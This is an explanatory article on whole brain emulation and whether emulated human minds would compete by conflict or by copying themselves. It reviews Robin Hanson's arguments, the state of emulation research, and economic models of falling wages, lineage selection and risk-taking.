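# Would emulated human minds fight or outbreed each other?

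## What emulations are and what the dispute is about

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for turning a particular person's brain into software. The result, called an emulation (also an "upload" or "em"), would be a computer model of that brain that would talk, remember, work and worry as the person would. Nobody has built one. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about emulations for more than thirty years, largely because software is easy to copy, and a population that can copy itself in moments would grow and compete quite differently from a human one. The dispute here is about how it would compete. On one view, the emulations that are best at paying for new copies would come to own most of the economy without attacking anyone. On the other, emulations would bring human aggression with them, or land in situations where fighting is to their advantage, and force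 would decide which of them prevailed.

### Making an emulation

Most of the debate relies on a description of the technology by Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher who later became an economist. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, starts from small pieces of the brain, which could be synapses, single cells or clusters of cells. Scientists would only need to learn how each piece's state changes in response to its inputs. They can hope to do this because each piece has limited internal states and limited ways of acting on its neighbours. Technicians would then take one real brain apart and record every piece, its state and its connections. A computer would run models of all the pieces together, with some kind of eyes, ears and hands attached.

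In symbols, let s_i(t) be the state of unit i at time t. At each tick of the clock the computer works out

s_i(t+1) = f_k( s_i(t), signals reaching i at time t )

where k is the kind of unit that i belongs to. The rules f are general science, one for each kind of unit. The starting states and the wiring are data about one person. No theory of memory, language or character enters anywhere, which is why nobody needs to understand the brain as a whole. Hanson compares the job to porting a program to a new machine: a programmer who knows the language can move the program without knowing how it works.

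The rules do have to be good enough. Hanson expects small errors to have little lasting effect, because brains are stable against small disturbances, but he expects emulations that are nearly right to go mad or attempt suicide. His example of a fatal omission is the hormonal regulation of emotions. That matters for a dispute about violence, because anyone who infers the tempers of emulations from human tempers assumes that emulation accurately reproduces the slow chemistry behind anger and fear.

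Neuroscientists now use the word "emulation" more strictly than Hanson did. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve it for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour at some chosen level of detail, and call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which may write convincingly in the diarist's style but will probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it doesn't. The distinction matters for conflict because a good imitation of a person's conversation is poor evidence of what that person would do under threat of deletion.

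### What follows from being software

The argument depends first on Hanson's assumption that builders would give an emulated brain extra wiring that lets a machine easily read out its whole current state and write in another. An emulation could then change bodies or travel down an ordinary communication line. The same wiring would also put it in danger. Hanson notes that a thief who gets hold of one copy could make millions of slaves from it, that torture need leave no physical trace, and that an experimenter could run the same mind repeatedly from an identical starting point, changing one thing each time.

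Anyone with access to an emulated mind can copy it. Loading a saved mind (a template) onto a second computer while the first keeps running produces two people who share a past and diverge from then on. All the copies descended from one scanned person form a lineage. A child takes about two decades to become a trained adult, but a copy of a contract lawyer can practise contract law immediately. Hanson concludes that the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories can produce hardware and somebody can pay for it, and that wages would fall towards the lowest that any capable emulation will accept.

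The same technology also allows backups. If an accident destroys an emulation, its owner or friends can install its last saved state in new hardware, though everything since the save is lost. Some people would still regard that as death. Others, Hanson suggests, would see it as something like forgetting a party after drinking too much. Emulations with the second view would take risks that those with the first would refuse.

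Finally, emulations can run at different speeds. Hanson calculated that a human-shaped body about 7 mm tall could house a brain running some 260 times faster than ours on about 16 watts. His assumptions about molecular-scale computers were speculative in 1994 and still are. That emulation would experience a calendar month of negotiation as nearly 22 years. If hardware cost rises in proportion to speed, one emulation at 260 times human speed costs as much to run as 260 at human speed, and a lineage has to choose between them. Most of the later argument depends on this running cost, meaning the rent on the hardware, power and bandwidth that keep one emulation going.

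### Temperament, and what settles the outcome

Whether emulations would fight or outbreed each other is really two questions, and people on both sides conflate them. The first is whether emulated people would be disposed to violence. The second is what would determine who holds the hardware, energy and money. This could be violence or competitive fertility, in which a lineage gains by paying for more copies than its rivals.

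Answering the first question does not answer the second. Suppose two lineages each hold 50 units of hardware and have no ill will toward each other or taste for fighting. One grows faster, and the slower one expects to end up with 10 units if they stay at peace. A war now would destroy 20 of the 100 units and give each side an even chance of taking the remaining 80, so the slower lineage can expect 40 units from war. If it cares only about its holdings and can't get a binding promise from the other side, it attacks.

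In another case, the formerly slower lineage is vicious and values victory in itself as much as 10 extra units of hardware. The other side no longer grows faster, and war would leave only 10 units. An even chance of winning is then worth 10 units, 5 in hardware and 5 in satisfaction. Peace is worth 50, so the vicious lineage does not attack and competes by making copies.

So evidence about human aggression can answer only part of the question. The answer also depends on how destructive weapons are, who is growing, and whether anyone can make promises binding.

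### The argument since 1994

Hanson's essay, published in the magazine *Extropy*, makes two separate points that a reader could combine into the claim "fertility instead of warfare", but he neither uses that phrase nor argues that reproduction would replace war. First, he argues that evolution among emulations would favour lineages that earn the highest long-run return on their investments, including new copies, because money buys copies directly. Second, he sees "no clear military implications" in the change, apart from the speed of the transition and the general risks of any upheaval. Soldiers with backups need not fear death, but he treats this as another case of labour getting cheaper, which is little evidence of whether attack or defence has the advantage.

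People often credit him with a stronger position than this. He says that emulation leaves the balance between attack and defence unclear, not that defence wins, and the exception he makes for a fast transition could be a large one. He also doesn't claim that emulations would be gentle. He writes that some copy families might be very loyal, while others might fight constantly.

Hanson and the sociologist James Hughes debated the essay in 2006. The subject came up again in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing over how suddenly machine intelligence would arrive. Carl Shulman asked there what would happen to emulations facing eviction, which means being switched off because they can no longer pay their running costs. Hanson had suggested in 1994 that emulations might come to accept eviction. Shulman's 2010 paper discussed superorganisms,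 groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's aims. Hanson published a book on emulations, *The Age of Em*, in 2016.

### How far the research has got

In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation. They divide the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring and running a model of it, and find large progress in all three since 2008. But no model yet faithfully emulates any animal, even a worm. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The nearest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the nervous system in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons.

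Mapping has gone further, and researchers now have complete wiring diagrams for the worm and the adult fruit fly. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus published a wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented for Google in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. According to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, the map contains over 166,000 neurons of 11,691 types, more neurons than any earlier brain reconstruction. Within days a hobbyist had connected a simulation of the network to the video game *Doom*, but he chose which cells would fire the gun, so we can learn little about flies from the result. The map records the neurons' shapes and connections but leaves out much of the electrical and chemical behaviour that the rules f would have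 to capture.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the fly map. The largest human sample mapped down to the synapse is a cubic millimetre of cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the brain. People had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 a neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, which is an underestimate because mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace.

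Computers are less of an obstacle. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany have shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a network with as many neurons (20 billion) and connections (100 trillion) as a human cortex. He also quotes the Sussex physicist Thomas Nowotny, who points out that a simulation does not reproduce the brain just by matching its size. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a more detailed model of a mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run by a Japanese and American team. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it models mouse cortex in general rather than the brain of any one mouse.

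That gap is the important one for this dispute, because lineages, loyalty among copies and inherited tempers all presuppose the copy of an individual. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, in The Brighter Side of News, covers a review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues at the University of Warwick, who argue that measuring one living brain well enough is harder than computing it. They are discussing a "digital twin" that keeps updating from its living original. An emulation wouldn't need the updates, but it would still need the first complete measurement, and the methods that can resolve synapses work on dead tissue. Stanford announced its own digital twin project in November 2026, to be trained on five years of new data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about the project's feasibility and use.

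People in the field forecast long timelines for emulating a human brain. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that today's readers could plausibly live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades rather than a few years. The summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* describes a nearer target, animals with fewer than a million neurons.

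### Whether AI comes first

Hanson's scenario requires that designing intelligence from scratch is so hard that engineers can copy a brain before they can write a program to match one. He says the era of emulations would end once human-level AI became available at competitive hardware cost. Similarly, according to 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, emulation seems likely this century unless other forms of AI arrive first and change the course of events.

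Critics writing in 2026 think the condition will fail, partly because of timing. Even advocates of emulation forecast that a human emulation is decades away. Much of the work is physical. Researchers have to fix, slice, stain and image tissue, then try the whole process on mice before anyone tries it on a person, and better software can't speed up the chemistry much. Partial success also helps AI designers, who can use what a research programme has learned about some of the brain's methods before it is able to copy a person.

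The other part is cost, which can be roughly estimated. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware limits for large brains. At 16 bytes per connection, the 100 trillion connections of the Jülich network would need 1.6 petabytes of memory. The biggest graphics processors in their comparison hold 288 gigabytes, so memory alone would require about 5,600 of them. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, one emulation would cost nearly $17,000 an hour to run, even supposing it keeps up with human speed. Hanson's 1994 guess was much lower: 10^15 bits of memory, which would need about 430 processors and cost $1,300 an hour. If an AI system can do the same job on ten such processors, it costs $30 an hour, and no employer will pay an emulation much more than that.

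Cheaper chips would not help emulations compete with AI, because they would reduce the cost of AI in the same proportion. Only a simpler emulation would help, one that leaves out whatever in the brain doesn't affect the work. Nobody knows how much a modeller could remove before the emulation was no longer the same person.

The timing argument looks stronger than the cost argument, because it rests on the present state of laboratories, while the cost argument rests on a guess about memory that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. Neither is decisive, since governments might halt AI development long enough for emulation to catch up, and some customers might pay extra for work by a human mind. Without something like this, emulations might still exist as people who wanted to go on living and could afford it, but they would not earn enough to pay for the copies that Hanson's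 population explosion depends on.

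## How cheap copying raises numbers and lowers wages

Nobody would copy a worker for profit if each copy cost $17,000 an hour to run, but at $1 an hour, a lawyer who bills $100 an hour would be worth copying many times.

### The contract lawyer's decision

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and paintings, and the copy would start without them. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on what it can earn.

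The copy doesn't need any money to begin with. A lender can pay for its hardware and take repayments out of its wages. Let w be the wage the copy can expect, d the repayments and m the lowest income, after repayments, at which she thinks its life would be worth living. She agrees to the copy if

w − d ≥ m

Suppose w is $100 an hour, d is $1 and m is $4. The copy would have $95 an hour more than it needs, so she agrees to be copied. Each copy adds another contract lawyer looking for work, which lowers the wage slightly, and she keeps making copies until the wage falls to her threshold, here $5. Her threshold might be different if she likes the company of copies or dislikes the competition, but she will still have one. If the copies rent their hardware instead of buying it on credit, the running cost replaces d.

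### Why a few willing people are enough

Hanson accepts that most people might refuse to make copies on these terms, but he thinks it would make little difference. The wage depends on the least demanding person who can do the job, much more than on the average person's minimum. Suppose technicians have scanned 1,000 contract lawyers, of whom 999 won't let a copy work for less than $50 an hour and one will accept $5. All of them may make copies while the wage is above $50. Below that, only the lawyer who accepts $5 keeps making copies, until the wage falls to $5. There are now far more contract lawyers than before, but most of the original ones have lost their work, and a large share of those still practising are copies of the one who accepted $5.

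In practice it would take a few such people, because a single one could hold out for higher pay. Hanson (2016) sets the condition that there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. In *The Age of Em*, he estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs, and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

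Training would not keep wages up for long either. If it costs $500,000 to train one lawyer, she has to earn all of it back, but a million copies of her would each have to earn back only 50 cents. Hanson told io9, in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, that the wage in each type of job would fall to the sum of three things: the cost of the hardware, the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. Copies also share the cost of scanning. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that N copies of one person need one brain scan, while emulations of N people need N.

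Rare talent would also stop earning a premium. In a passage from the book quoted in Bryan Caplan's Econlib review, Hanson argues that the most skilled emulations would be as plentiful as any others, since anyone can copy them. Employers who now hire janitors because lawyers are expensive would hire more lawyers.

### A model of the falling wage

A standard equation for output shows how far this could go:

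Y = A K^a N^(1−a)

Y is total output, N is the number of workers, and K is everything they work with, such as machines, buildings and land. A is the level of technology, and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to the owners of K. Employers who compete for workers pay each one what an extra worker adds to output, which is

w = (1−a) A (K/N)^a

The wage falls as N rises, because more workers share the same K. If emulations want nothing beyond their running cost c, copying stops when w = c, at which point

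N = K [(1−a)A/c]^(1/a)

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that a = 1/2, K and A are fixed, and the starting wage is 100 times the running cost. The wage is then proportional to 1/√N, so the number of workers must rise 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings, for the wage to fall 100-fold to the running cost. Output is proportional to √N and rises 100-fold, as does the income of the owners of K, who receive half of all output. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson puts wages at about two-thirds of income in rich countries, which would make a about 1/3. The same fall in wages would then need a million times as many workers, and output would rise 10,000-fold.

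The weakest assumption here is that K stays fixed. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the same equation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can replace human workers at every task. If K doubles whenever N doubles, K/N doesn't change and neither does the wage. Wages fall only if something that production needs can't grow as fast as N. In the short run that could be factories and railways, and in the long run land and energy. Better technology could offset the shortage for a time. The article gives, as a guess, a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below what a human needs to live on within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

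But a wage that stays level can still be a subsistence wage. If $1 of hardware rent buys $100 worth of legal work, hardware is a better investment than almost any factory, and investors will keep buying it until that is no longer true. If chip makers can't keep up with demand, the rent rises towards $100, and an emulation that still earns $100 can only just pay it. The hardware's owner gets the increase. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for AGI. In his model, wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, but on average they end up higher than before AGI. A human could live well on such a wage, but an emulation would have to spend nearly all of it on hardware rent.

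### Values and subsistence as limits

Hanson distinguishes two points at which copying could stop. At the values limit, a copy could survive on the going wage, but almost no capable emulation thinks such a life worth creating. At the subsistence limit, emulations that lowered their standard of living would work so much worse that they couldn't afford even the lower standard.

The two limits can be far apart. In the worked example with a running cost of $1, a lineage that stops at $5 has grown 400-fold, while one that continues to $1 has grown 10,000-fold. Hanson expects the values limit to fail because people with high minimums will stop copying while those with low minimums continue. That depends on which values spread as the population grows, but the process can start without anyone changing their values, as long as the people scanned have different minimums.

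The subsistence limit also depends partly on values. Hanson told io9 that a copy who works for eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per hour of work as one who also rests for sixteen. A lineage willing to work this way can undercut one that isn't, even on identical machines.

It is less clear how close wages would come to subsistence. A reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor, in *The Age of Em* (2016), asked whether Hanson meant 50% above subsistence or 1%, and thought the difference important. In an unsigned comment under the review, someone, apparently Hanson, guessed that 10% would be typical. A 10% margin would have little effect on the population, which in the worked case would grow about 8,300-fold instead of 10,000-fold. But the size of the margin would matter a great deal to the emulations. One earning 50% above its running cost could lose a third of its income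 and still cover that cost, while one earning 1% above would need savings to survive a bad week.

### Why human births have not had this effect

Human populations once behaved much like the model. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek describes a Malthusian age in which land was fixed, technology barely improved, and people had children until each worker produced only enough to live on. Once economies industrialised, technology and machines began to grow faster than the population, so labour became scarce and wages rose. Caplan calls the Malthusian model "a colossal failure for centuries" as an account of biological humans, but he thinks it would apply to minds that people can copy.

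Humans avoid the outcome the model predicts because richer people have tended to have fewer children, and even people who want large families can't have them quickly. Hanson's example is the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century, which makes each generation 4.5 times as large as the last. With 25-year generations, a population growing this fast would take about 150 years to increase 10,000-fold, while emulations that doubled every month would take just over a year.

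Lenders can also fund copying, because a copy can start repaying them straight away. Even a poor emulation can therefore have as many copies as lenders think will find work, even if everyone else is reluctant to make copies. Human parents pay for a child themselves and may get nothing back, so their wealth and wishes limit how many they have. Hanson thinks small groups of humans who value very large families might also take over eventually, but too slowly to matter while economies and cultures are changing so fast.

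### Hanson's growth model

Hanson later put the argument into a formal model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). The model covers any machine that can replace a human worker, including an emulation. Investors can buy machine workers, ordinary computers or any other kind of capital, so K is no longer fixed. Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year and computer prices halve every two years.

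While machine workers are too expensive to build, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Computers make people more productive, and wages rise. Once machine workers are worth building, the growth rate is

g = (g_A + s p) / (1 − b − s)

where g_A is the growth of general technology (0.01), p is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 0.35), s is the combined weight of labour and computers in production (0.27) and b is the weight of all other capital (0.5). This gives 45% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Wages fall along with the price of computers, and the number of machine workers grows faster than output.

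Almost all the acceleration comes from falling computer prices (p). If prices stopped falling, the same formula would give growth of about 4.3% a year, no faster than before, and wages would level off at the cost of a machine worker. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, the economy would double in a little under three years. So the model gives explosive growth only if computer prices keep falling quickly after emulations arrive.

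Raising the weights of all the inputs by a fifth brings Hanson's doubling time below six months. Reserving some jobs for humans, because customers want to be served by a real person, lengthens it to 27 months. In a version where technology improves with use, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months when machines take over less than 4% of labour's weight in production. If they take over slightly more, the model has no steady growth rate. Hanson calls his main estimates conservative because they leave out this feedback. However, he also assumes that factories can produce any kind of capital instantly and that nothing wears out, and both assumptions make growth faster.

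His later estimates are faster still. In the IEEE Spectrum article he argues that the shifts to farming and to industry each sped up growth 60- to 250-fold, and that another such shift would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. His own figures imply a longer doubling time of three weeks to three months (15 years divided by 60 to 250). In *The Age of Em* he estimates a few weeks, based on this historical pattern and on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods. Both estimates rely at least partly on extrapolating from two past transitions, which is a small sample.

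Other economists agree on less than this. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income. Whether wages rise or fall depends on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which surveys later work, calls the forecasts of output "radically assumption-sensitive".

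### Hardware, jobs and restraint

Hardware would severely limit the number of emulations at first. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform 10^21 operations per second and a human brain between 10^16 and 10^18, so they could run between 1,000 and 100,000 emulations at human speed. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an estimate of 10^22 for the world's computers, which would raise the upper figure to a million. If hardware capacity doubled every two years, the 13 doublings in the worked case would take about 27 years.

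Hanson (1998) answered this kind of objection in a mailing-list message, *Re: overpopulation - more*. The writer Damien Broderick had suggested that much depends on whether an emulation needs a supercomputer or something the size of a grain of sand. Hanson replied that the hardware affects how many emulations there are, and perhaps their speed, but not the prediction of subsistence wages. He is right that wages would still only cover running costs, because scarce hardware raises the rent. But a million emulations could not replace most of the human workforce, and a change that takes 27 years gives governments and rival lineages far more time to react than one that takes a year.

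Employers might also be slow to absorb new workers. Hanson notes that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, and that the first emulations would mostly have human colleagues and manage processes built for human speeds. Thinking faster would not help them much at first. If employers could take on only 20% more workers each year, the workforce would take about 50 years to grow 10,000-fold, giving factories and technology time to grow too. Wages would then fall more slowly, and by less if technology improved enough.

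Differences in skill have more effect on which lineages grow than on the total number of emulations. Hanson concedes that a large family of copies may think too much alike for creative work, though he expects clients to value a lawyer whose thousands of copies have a known record. He also expects programmers to lose their jobs before janitors, since early emulations would lack good bodies. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that humans could keep physical work for a long time if automating it takes enough computing power. That applies less to emulations, whose brains already handle sight and movement and who would mainly need cheap robots. If no emulation knows a trade, a lender can pay for one to learn it, provided the wage covers the cost. One lineage is unlikely to fill every job, but not many would be needed. Hanson told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that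 most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans.

Owners could also limit the number of copies to keep wages high, much as software companies charge more than the cost of a download. Hanson expects some of this, because someone has to recover the cost of training, and he suggests that families might decide centrally how many copies to make. The wage model can show how much difference it would make. Suppose k equally good lineages each choose the number of copies that earns them the most above running cost, taking the others' numbers as given. The wage settles at c/(1 − a/k). With the figures of the worked case and a running cost of $1 an hour, the results are:

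| Competing lineages | Hourly wage | Rise in numbers | Hourly surplus of all lineages, per original worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | 2,500-fold | $2,500 |
| 2 | $1.33 | 5,625-fold | $1,875 |
| 10 | $1.05 | 9,025-fold | $475 |
| Very many | $1.00 | 10,000-fold | $0 |

Even a lineage with no competitors would bring the wage down from $100 to $2, because it earns more from extra copies than it loses on the wages of existing ones. This holds for labour as a whole, where the model assumes that a 1% wage cut creates about 2% more jobs. But if a lineage controlled a single trade, such as contract law, and lower fees brought in hardly any new work, it would keep its numbers small and its fees high until another lineage trained for that trade.

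Restraint also requires copies within a lineage not to undercut one another. A reader on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias objected that plenty of them would if the alternative was death, and that "no contract magically enforces itself". A lineage that controls the hardware its copies run on could stop them, but this would be much harder if each copy rented its own. In the passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson assumes that emulations have not organised to avoid competing. Laws could also restrict copying, if governments could enforce them.

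The table also shows that each of two competing lineages earns about $940 an hour for every original worker, and that either would earn $2,500 if the other disappeared. Neither can recover any of that difference by making more copies.

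## Which lineages would come to dominate

Competing lineages would differ in their habits as well as in the wages they accept. Some would spend more on comfort, some would copy themselves at every chance, and some would refuse any task that might end in deletion. If copies inherit these habits, the ones that make a lineage grow fastest will become the most common.

### Why selection would be faster than among humans

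Among humans, as with the Hutterites, this kind of selection works too slowly to matter. The last few centuries of rising wealth cover only about a dozen generations, and Hanson thinks Europe's populations are declining temporarily because values have not yet caught up with a changed world. An emulated population that doubled every month would go through a dozen generations in a year.

Inheritance would also be more exact than it is in humans. A child gets half its genes from each parent and picks up many of its values from other people, while a copy starts with all of its original's beliefs and desires. A lineage could also spend any extra income directly on making more copies.

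Investors could speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values to lend to, because those people would be the most likely to repay. Hanson adds that someone could use drugs or even torture to change copies' values, restarting from the same saved state until they got the values they wanted. He doesn't advocate this, and suspects that human values vary enough to make it unnecessary.

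Hanson expects that once most emulations are copies of the people willing to work for the least, values will change only as fast as they drift with age or adjust to hardship. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) asked why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. He was criticizing the detailed social picture in *The Age of Em*, but his point agrees well with the 1994 argument about selection.

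### What economists have derived about inherited preferences

Hanson builds on a model from *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990), in which population size depends on how people work, save and consume. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences with the highest biological fitness that resources allow, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. People save as if they cared about every future generation as much as their own.

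Economists call this way of saving the golden rule. It is the saving rate that gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations, as Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving*. In the production equation used for the falling wage, that rate is *a*, or a third of income if *a* is 1/3.

Real people fit the model poorly. Collins notes that saving rates in developed Western countries are well below the golden-rule rate. Collins also writes in *Impatience and aggregate risk* that evolutionary models typically predict discount rates of a couple of per cent a year, while measured rates are often 10% or more. So either the models leave something out or modern humans are far from equilibrium.

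Copying would remove one source of impatience. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), Rogers calculated that sexual reproduction should produce a discount rate of ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so a benefit that reaches the child a generation later must be twice as large as what the parent gave up. This factor of two would disappear for emulations because a copy inherits everything from the original.

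In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) reported a similar conclusion from a paper by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley. He said that asexual reproduction selects for investors who are as patient as possible, hold accurate beliefs and are moderately cautious about risk. He thought the same analysis applied whether people cloned themselves or designed their offspring.

### How a small advantage builds up

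Robson and Samuelson (2026), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, start from a general principle: people whose preferences produce the highest growth rate eventually make up nearly the whole population. How long "eventually" takes is easy to work out for two lineages. Let s be the share of their combined wealth that lineage 1 holds, and let g1 and g2 be their growth rates. Then

ds/dt = s(1−s)(g1−g2)

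The share changes slowly while either lineage is tiny and fastest when they are equal. The ratio s/(1−s) grows exponentially at the rate g1−g2. To go from 1% to 99%, lineage 1 has to raise that ratio from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes

ln(9,801)/(g1−g2) = 9.19/(g1−g2)

With an advantage of 1 percentage point a month, this takes about 77 years (919 months), and with 10 points a month, a little under eight years (about 92 months). A human group with an advantage of 1 point a year would need 919 years.

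The same equation works for headcounts if g is the copying rate minus the eviction rate. Biologists use similar models. *Natural Selection and Density-Dependent Population Growth* (Desharnais and Costantino, 1983) found that selection in sparse populations acts on the difference between average recruitment and average mortality.

The speed of selection depends only on the difference between lineages' growth rates, so fast copying does not guarantee fast selection. If two lineages both double about every month but their growth rates differ by 1 percentage point a month, the faster one still needs 77 years to dominate. But large differences are more likely when everyone is growing quickly. Doubling every month is continuous growth of 69% a month, so a lineage that grows a tenth more slowly has a growth rate about 7 points lower.

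If financial markets are a guide, the most successful lineages may take a long time to dominate. In *Dreamtime Finance*, Hanson writes that a century of large markets has not been nearly long enough for the best long-run investment strategies to dominate. He thinks the main barrier is that funds can't or won't reinvest most of their gains. Even a fund with an advantage of 2 percentage points a year would need 460 years to grow from 1% to 99% of the market.

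### Why the most prolific copiers lose

Hanson expects the lineages that earn the highest long-run return to win, and these are not the ones that copy most. He counts skills and even leisure as investments alongside copies. Lineages that are reluctant to copy themselves end up with less wealth and fewer members. Those that copy because they like being numerous get ahead in numbers for a while, then fall behind in both numbers and wealth.

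Suppose three lineages each have $3,000 and work in separate trades, and a copy costs $100 to set up. Each lineage does its most valuable work first, so the first ten copies bring in $120 each over a year, the next ten $105 each, and the ten after that $90 each. A lineage that stops at ten copies ends the year with $3,200, and one that stops at twenty ends with $3,250. The lineage that makes thirty has the most copies but the least money, $3,150.

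Recklessness costs more when returns are uncertain. Suppose a lineage can repeat a bet with an even chance of winning. A win returns the stake and a profit of twice the stake, and a loss takes the stake. If the lineage stakes a fraction f of its wealth each time, a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + 2f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Wins and losses roughly balance over many rounds, so the long-run growth rate per round is

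½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 1/4.

| Share of wealth staked | Effect of one win and one loss | Long-run growth per round | Average wealth after 10 rounds, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.08 | 3.8% | 1.6 |
| 25% | × 1.125 | 5.9% | 3.2 |
| 50% | × 1 | 0% | 9.3 |
| 75% | × 0.625 | −23.5% | 24 |
| 100% | × 0 | ruin | 58 |

(The growth rates are continuously compounded.)

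Staking everything on each bet gives by far the highest average wealth, but that average comes entirely from a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning ten times in a row and ending with 59,049 times the original wealth. Otherwise the lineage ends with nothing, and even one that wins all ten bets is certain to be ruined eventually if it keeps staking everything.

Ten rounds may be too few for caution to win, however. Suppose 1,000 lineages stake all their wealth on separate bets each round, while another 1,000 stake a quarter of theirs. After ten rounds, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the reckless lineages survives, and a lone survivor would hold about 95% of everyone's wealth. After twenty rounds, the chance that any survive is about 1 in 1,000. But if the survivor became cautious at round ten, a lineage that had succeeded by gambling would still dominate the economy.

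In a footnote to the 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that evolution would favour values roughly neutral to risk over the long term. This seems to imply values roughly logarithmic in the returns to short, independent periods. Someone with logarithmic values cares equally about every doubling of wealth, whether from $1 to $2 or from $1,000 to $2,000, and would do almost anything to avoid losing everything. Offered the bet above, such a person would stake a quarter of their wealth. Gamblers and investors call this approach the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who described it in 1956.

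Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, review whether markets select for this. In their 1992 model, a trader with logarithmic values, accurate beliefs and a saving rate at least as high as anyone else's eventually owns everything. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes* (2009) concludes that investors must follow the Kelly rule or end up marginal, but it also notes how volatile the rule's results are.

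Later work has qualified this. If traders can insure against every possible event, their survival depends only on patience and accurate beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk. If they can't, traders with accurate beliefs may save too little and lose out to optimists. High saving helps in all these models, so Hanson's case for patience is stronger than his case for logarithmic caution.

### Caring less about the end of one copy

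A lineage can take much more risk with bets that its copies make separately than with bets that stake its whole fortune. Suppose a copy costs $100 and has a one in ten chance of earning $2,000 before its money runs out and its landlord evicts it. A lineage that funds 100 such attempts spends $10,000 and can expect ten successes, worth $20,000 in total. It loses money about 2% of the time.

The investment also means ending ninety copies. Emulations that see this as ninety deaths will probably turn the investment down, while those that see it as ninety lost memories will double their money. Hanson expects selection to favour the second attitude. His book *The Age of Em* describes a world where most emulations are temporary copies that exist only for one short task. Even a copy that accepted the risk beforehand may resist being ended once it has lost.

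The calculation also requires the risks to be independent, but copies of one template share the same blind spots. If the template has misjudged the market, all 100 copies may fail together, so the lineage is less diversified than its size suggests.

### Early scans and better templates

Hanson expects the first people scanned to have a strong advantage if scanning a brain costs far more than copying an emulation, or if hardware is already cheap enough to run the first emulations very fast. They could have more experience, lower costs and a proven record. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. He suggests many of the first people scanned could be cryonics patients, who had themselves frozen in the hope of revival, if scientists found it easier to get legal permission to dissect their brains.

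A head start is hard to overcome through faster growth alone. If one lineage doubles every month and a rival starts from the same size a year later, the first is already 4,096 times as large. A rival that grows 1 point a month faster needs another 832 months to catch up, and one that grows 10 points faster needs 83. Hanson concludes that delaying the technology would make the outcome more unequal, because better computers would let the first emulations run faster and copy more cheaply.

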